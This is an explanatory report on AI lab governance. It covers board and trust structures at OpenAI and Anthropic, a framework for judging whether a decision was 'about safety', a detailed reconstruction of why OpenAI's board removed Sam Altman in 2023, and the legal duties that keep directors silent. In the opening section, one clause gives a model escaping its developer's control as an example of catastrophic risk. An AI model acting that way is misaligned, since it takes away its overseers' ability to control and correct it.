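# Why the public cannot tell whether an AI lab's governance decisions are about safety

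## What would make an AI lab's decision "about safety"?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what the technology can do. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take a great deal of data and computing power to build. Frontier models are the most capable of these. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

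A governance decision is a choice by a lab's board or leadership about who runs the lab, which rules bind it, or whether it trains, uses or releases a model. Labs often say they made such a decision for safety, by which they usually mean preventing large-scale harm. The California statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, for instance because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. Critics often suspect that the lab had another motive, such as money, rivalry with another lab or a quarrel between executives. Outsiders mostly lack the evidence to tell who is right. They also tend to misunderstand each other, because "about safety" can mean several things.

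### Who decides inside a lab

AI labs are ordinarily governed like any other corporation. According to Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its own structure, a board of directors oversees the company and chooses the chief executive, who works with other leaders to hire and manage everyone else. The chief executive makes or delegates most decisions about models, but the board can replace the chief executive, which is its bluntest power.

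According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice at both organizations. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee can also halt a model's release. In September 2026, the Foundation announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, to the committee. He and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, attend OpenAI Group's board only as non-voting observers, while most of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards.

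Anthropic gives the special role to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect and can remove a majority of the directors, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market flotation. The trustees' appointees became a majority only in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, was joining the board. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

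The extent of the trustees' power is harder to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes a trust that can block company decisions as well as pick directors. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement itself is not public.

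Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose decisions go through management. Google (2026) describes an internal Launch Review forum that approves model releases and a council on artificial general intelligence made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors.

### What reaches the public

Outsiders usually see an announcement first. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI stated that its model Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. A new model normally comes with a system card, the lab's report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Both draw on the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or pauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely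 from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the frameworks often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

Press reports fill some of the gaps, but they can be hard to verify. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team was still in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Readers who cannot see the company's staff list have little way to tell which account is right.

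None of this material records how anyone reached a decision, and the history of OpenAI's safety committee shows how much that leaves out. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other models. It took this testimony to establish that the committee had used its power at all, and Not For Private Gain notes that details of when and why are still missing.

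### Topic, motive and effect

Someone who calls a decision "about safety" may mean that the people involved were arguing over a risk (its topic), that the decision would have been different without concern about a risk (its motive), or that the decision lowered the risk (its effect).

In a hypothetical case, a lab has finished a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, and its board votes to hold the model back for three months.

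- **Topic only.** The directors spend the whole meeting arguing about hacking. But the lab has no spare chips on which to run the model for customers, and would have waited three months anyway. A rival releases an equally capable model that week, so the delay protects nobody.
- **Motive only.** The meeting deals entirely with pricing. One director, whose vote settles the matter, privately fears the hacking and votes for delay on that account. The rival releases its model all the same.
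- **Effect only.** Nobody mentions hacking or thinks of it; the directors are waiting for chips. No rival has a comparable model, and during the three months software companies happen to repair the flaws that the model would have found.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others. Minutes of the meeting would show whether the topic was safety. Tests of the model and information about what rivals were offering can help show the decision's effect. Most public arguments about labs are about motive, which is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the directors would have done in a situation that never arose.

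A stated reason is the reason a lab gives in public. It is a pretext if it was not also an operative reason, even if the stated reason itself is true. In the topic-only version, the board could truthfully announce that the model is dangerous, but the announcement would falsely imply that the board waited for that reason. An independent laboratory could confirm every claim about the model's hacking ability without learning whether that ability influenced the board's decision.

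### Mixed motives

Labs make most decisions for several reasons, often by design. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations, companies with a legal duty to a stated public purpose as well as to their investors. In its filing to go public, Anthropic describes a requirement to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly describes "balancing safety with innovation". Evidence that directors discussed revenue before a decision they attributed to safety therefore proves little, because they were supposed to discuss it.

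What matters is whether each consideration made a difference to the decision. Suppose a board gives a release 10 points for revenue, subtracts points for danger and for the cost of scarce chips, and releases the model if the total is above zero. In all three of these invented cases, the board holds the model back.

| Danger | Chips | Total | Total without the danger | Total without the chip cost | Operative reason |
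|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −3 | −5 | +7 (release) | −2 (hold) | Danger |
| −6 | −7 | −3 | +3 (release) | +4 (release) | Both |
| −12 | −11 | −13 | −1 (hold) | −2 (hold) | Neither by itself |

In the middle case, the question "was it safety or was it money?" has no good answer, because the board needed both considerations to reach its decision. In the bottom case, either consideration was enough to stop the release, so removing one would not have changed the decision, and by the strict definition neither was operative. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A board that said "the danger alone would have stopped us" would be telling the truth, yet by the same definition it would be offering a pretext. A critic who shows that the lab would have waited anyway has shown that concern about safety was unnecessary to the decision, but that concern may still have been sufficient.

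When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure in 2025, they obtained a commitment that its directors would consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, in decisions on safety and security. Whether a decision counts as "about safety" therefore determines which reasons OpenAI's directors may use. But the company has not publicly explained how it interprets the scope of "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain observes. Commercial motives could also still influence safety decisions, because OpenAI describes its structure as one in which mission and commercial success advance together, and a director who believes that can treat revenue as a means to the mission.

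### When the group has no reason of its own

So far we have treated the board as a single person with a single scorecard. But real boards vote, and a vote can produce a decision that the board as a group has no reason for.

Suppose three directors are deciding whether to remove an executive accused of hiding a failed safety test, holding an undisclosed stake in a supplier, and driving out senior staff. Each director thinks any one of these allegations, if true, would justify removal. But each director believes only one allegation, a different one in each case.

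| | Hid a failed test | Undisclosed stake | Drove out staff | Remove? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Director B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Director C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Board | No, 1–2 | No, 1–2 | No, 1–2 | Yes, 3–0 |

The directors vote unanimously to remove the executive, though a two-to-one majority rejects each allegation. If the chair had put the allegations to a vote first and let those results decide the removal, the executive would have kept the job without any director changing their mind.

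The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem can arise under any voting rule that meets three conditions. The rule accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives every member equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same method, based only on the members' views on that proposition. When a group uses such a rule to judge several logically connected propositions, as the board does here, some combinations of opinions will make its judgements inconsistent or incomplete. A group can avoid this by giving up one of the conditions. For example, the board could vote on the grounds first and derive the decision from them, but it may then have to keep an executive whom every director wants to remove.

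Under the test for operative reasons, whether the executive's removal by the three directors was "about safety" depends on the company's bylaws. Without the failed safety test, Director A would have switched sides, but the executive would still have been removed by two votes to one. The same holds for the other two grounds, so under majority rule none of them was operative. If the bylaws had required unanimity, all three would have been. This seems odd, because the directors' motives would be the same under either rule.

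Each of the three directors still had a real reason, and an outsider who could question all of them would learn exactly what happened. But the board as a whole had no single reason. The directors could honestly sign a statement that they had lost trust in the executive, but could agree on nothing more specific. Vague wording is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up, which matters when interpreting OpenAI's removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

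The example is simpler than a real board, where directors talk before they vote and one may come to share a colleague's complaint. List and Pettit also think that groups can form their own judgements if they organise themselves to do so. A board that votes on a written reason has that reason on record, even if some members privately had others.

### How much a stated reason is worth

Suppose there is a definite answer to whether concern about safety was decisive in a lab's decision. If the lab announces that it acted for safety, how much should that change what a listener believes?

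The standard tool is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Suppose a lab would cite safety in 90% of the decisions where safety was decisive and in 60% of those where it was not. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If safety is decisive in 100 of 200 decisions, the lab cites it in 90 of those 100 and in 60 of the other 100, so 90 of its 150 safety announcements are accurate. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that safety was decisive should therefore raise that to 60% after hearing the lab cite it.

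So when the lab cites safety, the probability rises only from 50% to 60%. It would be more informative if the lab gave some other reason, which it does in 10 of the first hundred cases and 40 of the second. A listener should then lower the probability from 50% to 20%.

The result in this example depends mostly on the 60%. A lab that has run short of chips can easily cite safety, which sounds better than a shortage. If something made the claim hard to use falsely, so that the figure fell to 10%, the ratio would be 9 and the same announcement would raise the listener's confidence to 90%. This is why costly signals, acts that are easier for a sincere lab than for an insincere one, are attractive.

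The 90% may also be too high. Even when safety was decisive, a lab may have reason not to say so, for fear of alarming customers or investors or inviting lawsuits. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's flotation filing as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If a lab cited safety in only half of the cases where it was decisive, and in 60% of the others, a mention of safety should slightly lower the listener's probability that it was decisive, to about 45%. The same sentence can therefore be stronger or weaker evidence depending on whether it appears in a prospectus or a blog post.

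Two people can agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree about the lab. With a ratio of 1.5, a sceptic who starts at 20% moves to 27%, and an admirer who starts at 80% moves to 86%. Repetition won't bring them together either. If a press release, a blog post and an interview were independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 3.4, enough to move a listener from 50% to 77%. But when all three come from the same communications office, they are close to one piece of evidence, and the listener should end up near 60%.

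## Why did OpenAI's board remove Sam Altman, and what did outsiders learn when?

On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board controlled the whole company at the time. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The other two directors were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the chair, who lost his seat the same day and quit in protest. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats.

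Outsiders now know a good deal about the board's decision to remove Altman, mainly because several participants had to testify under oath in a lawsuit. Most of that testimony came out in the spring of 2026, well over two years after Altman returned to his job.

### Five days in November 2023

The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, and that it had lost confidence in him. The board gave no examples. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, companies usually announce an executive's departure with faint praise or a euphemism, so many observers assumed the blunt wording had a bigger cause, perhaps a clash over the pace of development or a technical breakthrough.

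The statement gave outsiders almost no evidence of whether the removal was about safety. The board could have written the same thing whether it had caught Altman hiding a dangerous test result or a side business. The only hint that safety was involved was the mention of the board's responsibilities, since the board existed to ensure that OpenAI developed AI safely.

In a memo to staff that leaked on Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote that the removal was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed it to a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. This made a safety reason only slightly less likely. Lightcap was not a director, and with customers and investors watching, an executive in his position would be tempted to deny a safety problem even if there were one.

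Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, was better placed to know. The board made him interim chief executive on Sunday night, and he wrote on X that he had checked its reasoning before taking the job. He said the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Shear too had a company to hold together, but he had publicly favoured slowing AI development and had little reason to play down a safety motive. His denial therefore counts for more than Lightcap's. It ruled out a dispute over, say, whether to release a particular model, but not a more general worry about safety. Shear also promised to hire an independent investigator to produce a full report.

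The explanation that has held up best appeared that same week, when an anonymous person familiar with the board's thinking spoke to Axios. The source said the directors had gradually come to doubt that Altman was being candid, and that no single incident or leap in capability had prompted the removal. According to the source, the directors saw safe development as their primary job and thought they could not do it without being able to trust what he told them. This made a safety reason more likely, though an indirect one. But readers could not tell whether the source was a director, a director's friend or someone guessing. The directors, who had legal duties to the company to consider, published nothing that would have let anyone check.

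Meanwhile, hundreds of employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever also backed Altman's return, and later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The directors could have given way while still believing their original complaint, so the reversal is poor evidence about whether that complaint was sound.

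### The law firm's review, March 2024

The new board consisted of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of this board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings that was a few hundred words long.

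WilmerHale attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. The lawyers found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and partners. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also faulted the directors for moving quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

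WilmerHale's finding was the strongest evidence yet against a safety reason, since it came from people who had seen the documents and questioned members of the old board. But it covered only concerns about product safety, meaning a belief that some product may be dangerous. A director who thinks the products are fine so far, but no longer trusts the person who reports on them, has no such concern and may still be acting for the sake of safety. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's original statement had accurately given its reasons, including that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities.

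The phrase "did not mandate removal" is also less favorable to Altman than it sounds. Very little short of serious misconduct obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, so the phrase leaves open whether he misled the directors. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted at the time that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

In its November statement, the board said it had acted after "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable and without a full inquiry, yet judged the statement accurate. The lawyers may have meant only that the statement gave the directors' real reasons. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI published the firm's conclusions without its reasoning.

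OpenAI defends the review by citing its scale and the people who oversaw it. By the committee's account, WilmerHale had the resources and authority it needed, and former directors cooperated. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had played no part in the removal. Questioned later by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. He also said he had been too far from the investigation to judge its integrity.

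However, the committee that commissioned the review also controlled what the public learned about it. It released the summary in the same announcement where the board declared full confidence in Altman and restored him to his board seat. D'Angelo, a member of that board, had voted to remove Altman four months earlier. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or only about what was feasible.

### A director goes on the record, May 2024

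Toner gave her first long interview about the removal on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases lying outright. She said that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation whenever they raised a concern. Eventually, the four directors who dismissed him decided that they could not believe what he said.

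Toner also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not judge how well those processes worked. The board and WilmerHale had both described a loss of trust, but Toner was now saying what some of the alleged untruths were about. Her account was the most direct support for a safety reason that outsiders had heard so far.

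She rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board. She also said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing firing him, and the episode only confirmed their doubts. A skeptic could say she had a personal motive, since Altman was trying to remove her when she voted to remove him. Sutskever later testified that he had thought the paper was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported asking her to leave.

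Toner and McCauley had just argued in *The Economist* that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves under the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account of events at OpenAI. They pointed to WilmerHale's finding on product safety and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Their impression of him is weak evidence about how he behaved before November 2023, because he had good reason to be careful after losing his job for a lack of candour and regaining it. Few former employees were free to say publicly which account was right, because OpenAI's exit agreements had put their equity at risk if they criticised the company.

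### Sutskever's memo, autumn 2025

The information the directors had when they voted became public through *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. A magistrate judge ruled that Altman's removal was relevant to the case. Lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025, and press accounts had appeared by early November.

According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He wrote them a 52-page memo, which on its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a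 way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. Musk's lawyers had not received that memo when Sutskever was deposed, and Sutskever's lawyer said they had never asked for it.

Much of what the lawyers read aloud from the memo was about management. Sutskever included a section on "pitting people against each other" and another on "subtle retaliation" against Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He was also writing partly about his own treatment, complaining that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

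One section, however, was about safety. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior executive, on the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. The alleged lie concerned the review of GPT-4 Turbo. The directors read this allegation before they voted, which makes it considerably more likely that they had a safety reason for removing Altman.

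OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the evidence for it. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had believed in 2023 that he knew Altman's position, but he knew it only secondhand. He also had not checked several other stories with the people involved, because it had not occurred to him. He called the board's process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

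Eddy showed that the directors had investigated badly, but not that the allegation was false. Sutskever said he had learned nothing since to change his view, even though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. Directors who believed a mistaken report about a safety review could have acted on it as sincerely as on a correct one, so the truth of the allegation matters less to the board's motive than it might seem.

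The deposition also helps explain the timing. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. A series of departures created that majority. This change probably explains the timing better than a breakthrough or a frightening test result in the preceding weeks, which is what people looked for in 2023. At the trial, Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

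Eddy also explored a less flattering explanation for the removal, that some directors favoured a rival. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its links to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the removal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles, and he did not know which side had approached the other.

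This evidence can support either story. The merger talks came after the removal, when OpenAI had no settled leader, so they may have been a rescue plan. If Toner preferred Anthropic's leaders because she thought they were more careful, that was a safety reason, even though a lawyer could present it as disloyalty. Sutskever also recalled that executives warned at a meeting that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. She evidently ranked the company's purpose above its survival, at least when defending a decision she had already made.

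Sun (2025) concluded in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* that the crisis was a failure of governance and had nothing to do with ideology. That contrast is too sharp, because this board was supposed to govern the safe development of AI.

### The New Yorker's investigation, April 2026

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than a hundred people for an article in *The New Yorker*, which quoted from the internal memos. Marantz said in a WNYC Studios interview, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, that they had found no single conclusive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of small episodes. For example, colleagues remembered Altman claiming to be a champion table tennis player and then playing badly; he said the claim was probably a joke. More seriously, people alleged that he had deceived directors and executives about the safety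 testing that a product required.

The article also reported that some directors took the memos as proof that Altman's role "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that he could not be trusted with it, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). This makes a safety motive more likely, because these directors thought Altman's dishonesty might make him a danger to everyone, whereas an evasive manager is only a nuisance in most companies.

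Farrow and Marantz also reported that WilmerHale never wrote a report. OpenAI's summary is consistent with this, since it mentions several briefings to the committee but no written document. Lawyers often have reasons to deliver findings orally, and oral findings can be correct. But without a written report, OpenAI has nothing fuller to release that could settle the argument, and Shear's promise of a full report was not fulfilled. The March 2024 summary therefore deserves somewhat less weight than it seemed to at the time.

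Altman did not dismiss the criticism entirely. According to Farrow, he acknowledged that being a people pleaser had caused problems and said he had changed. Farrow found that Altman's critics ranged from people who considered him dangerous to people who considered him a bad manager, even by the standards of a company interested only in profit. Farrow himself leaned towards a less sinister reading.

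### Under oath, May 2026

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April. On 6 May the court played Murati's recorded testimony, which was the most important on the question of safety because so much of Sutskever's memo had come from her. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. The allegation was now supported by a first-hand account given under oath, but she and Sutskever still count as one source on this episode because he had heard the story from her.

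Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared that the company would fall apart. She reportedly said her criticism was about management.

McCauley's deposition followed on 7 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. On 11 May Sutskever described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. The table compares the main accounts.

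| Witness | On Altman's honesty | On oversight or safety | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati, former chief technology officer | Told different people opposite things and sometimes deceived her | Misinformed her about whether a model needed safety review | Khaleej Times, Futurism |
| Helen Toner, former director | "A pattern of behavior", with no single cause | Resisted the board's oversight | Ortutay and O'Brien |
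| Tasha McCauley, former director | Directors had "real doubts" that they could trust what he told them | Feared weak oversight just as the stakes for safety were rising | The Mendocino Voice |
| Ilya Sutskever, former director and chief scientist | "Consistent pattern of lying" | Conduct unhelpful to building AGI safely | Reuters, Republic World |
| Shivon Zilis, former director | Had raised concerns about him internally a couple of times | The board was extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with it | Khaleej Times |
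| Sam Altman | Rejected testimony that portrayed him as dishonest | Said that OpenAI's founders wanted no single person to control AGI | Ortutay and O'Brien |

Five of the six describe a problem with Altman's candour or communication, and none describes an argument about whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. They differ in how closely they tie his conduct to safety, roughly according to their jobs. Murati and Toner could be describing the same behaviour, and both could be right, because a boss who contradicts himself is a management problem for an executive and an oversight problem for a director who depends on him for information.

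Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the affair. Murati now runs a competing AI company. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, so her support for Toner's complaint about ChatGPT is weak evidence by itself. Altman had his job to defend, since Musk was asking the court to remove him.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that a chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. He did not know whether the assumed facts were true, so his testimony was not evidence about the removal.

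Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He also defended OpenAI's shift towards profit as the only way to raise the money needed for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. That defense answers Musk's complaint about the company's structure, but it has no bearing on what Altman told his directors in 2023.

### A verdict about the calendar

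On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. The jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach of charitable trust or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had sued in time was a question of fact.

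OpenAI won, but no court decided whether Altman had been honest with his board. Even a ruling on the merits might not have explained why four directors voted to remove him in November 2023, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed a charity and enriched its insiders.

### When honesty is a safety question

Three things are now reasonably clear. The directors removed Altman because they had stopped trusting him, so their stated reason was not a pretext, though it told outsiders little. No dangerous model or sudden breakthrough prompted the decision. Shear, WilmerHale and Toner agree on that, although they had different interests and Toner might have gained by saying otherwise. The directors had, however, received at least one allegation involving a safety review before they voted.

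Several former colleagues say Altman deliberately deceived people, and he denies being dishonest. People also dispute how much the safety allegation matters, since the woman who made it wanted him to stay. The public still does not know whether GPT-4 Turbo should have gone through the safety board but did not, what the old directors told WilmerHale, or how much the safety episode influenced each of them.

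Whatever the board's reasons, the removal may well have had the opposite effect from the one a safety-minded director would have wanted. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Farrow argues that Altman's return helped spread the view that caution about safety had no place in a race to build AGI.

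Honesty and safety need not be rival explanations for the board's decision, though people have often treated them that way. Suppose that one in ten of a lab's planned releases is dangerous, and that the board hears about the dangers only from the chief executive. If he reports every dangerous release, the board can rely on him when he says a release is safe. If he conceals half of them, then out of 100 releases he will call 95 safe, and 5 of those, about one in nineteen, will be dangerous. If he calls every release safe, one in ten of them will be dangerous, the same as the overall rate, so his reports are useless. The numbers are invented, but they show why directors might act before they know of any dangerous product, because once they stop believing the reports, they can't tell whether there is one.

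OpenAI's board was in a similar position. It had other sources of information, including Sutskever and Murati, but the directors who were not employees relied heavily on what Altman told them. So WilmerHale could be right that concerns about product safety did not lead to the removal, and the anonymous source from November 2023 could also be right that the directors removed Altman because they could not otherwise do their main job, which was safety.

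It is harder to say whether the directors would have kept Altman if they had not been worried about safety. Toner said that a board that cannot believe its chief executive is in "a completely unworkable place", which would be true at any company. But some of the directors evidently thought the future of humanity was at stake, and people who think that have less patience with evasive answers. Concern about safety was probably part of the motive for at least some of the four, but the evidence does not show that they would have tolerated the same conduct from the head of a company whose products were harmless.

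## Which legal duties keep directors and companies from giving their reasons?

The directors who removed Sam Altman had legal reasons for saying little about it, as directors of any large American company would. The relevant law comes mostly from Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet are incorporated, and from federal rules on evidence, trade secrets and the sale of shares. These laws restrict individual directors more than they restrict companies. A director usually needs the company's permission to explain a board's decision, while the company is often free to explain it but prefers not to.

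### The director's duty of confidentiality

Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of loyalty. Lawyers generally treat confidentiality as part of that duty, though its exact scope is unsettled, according to JD Supra. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) quotes Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. Allen wrote that a director may use information he receives from the company in confidence only for the deliberations and decisions of the board and its committees.

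Directors can see almost all of their company's information. Under the Delaware Code, they can examine corporate records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. According to Morris James (2024), they can also read the advice of the company's lawyers, including advice given before they joined the board if they need it to carry out their duties.

Directors may share very little confidential information. The main exception concerns shareholders who put a director on the board. Torys (2024) explains that a director may share confidential information with a shareholder who has the contractual right or the voting power to appoint that director, or whom the director also serves as a fiduciary or controller. A dispute at the gene-sequencing company Illumina shows how narrow this exception is. Duane Morris' *Circle of Trust* reports that entities affiliated with the investor Carl Icahn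 owned about 1.4% of the stock and sponsored candidates for the board, one of whom won a seat. The new director gave those entities confidential documents, which they used in a lawsuit against the other directors. The court struck that material from the complaint.

By the same test, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can probably hear confidential reasons from the directors it elects, and the OpenAI Foundation can hear them from OpenAI Group's directors. But trustees who learn a secret this way have no more right to publish it than the directors had.

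The board can authorise its members to disclose confidential information, so the duty of confidentiality most restricts directors who lose a vote. Suppose a board votes five to two to release a model. The five can approve a public statement of their reasons, but the two cannot publish a reply that draws on the same confidential test results.

Directors can still discuss public facts and their general opinions, and they must testify if a court orders it, as former OpenAI directors did in Musk's lawsuit. Because it is unclear exactly what they may disclose, a cautious former director may say nothing. Others accept some risk and speak in general terms, as Toner did in 2024.

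### Privilege and the lawyers' report

Attorney-client privilege lets a company refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it, so it does not forbid the company to speak. Companies are careful about what they disclose because if they publish part of what their lawyers found, they can lose the privilege over the rest.

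Baylor University in Texas hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton to review its handling of sexual assault, and in May 2016 the university published thirteen pages of findings and ten pages of recommendations. Ten women then sued and asked for the material behind the findings and recommendations. In *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University* (2017), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas ruled that Baylor had waived attorney-client privilege over the entire investigation. Baylor argued that it had released only facts, but the judge answered that the document presented those facts as the product of the lawyers' investigation, and so revealed what Baylor had told its lawyers.

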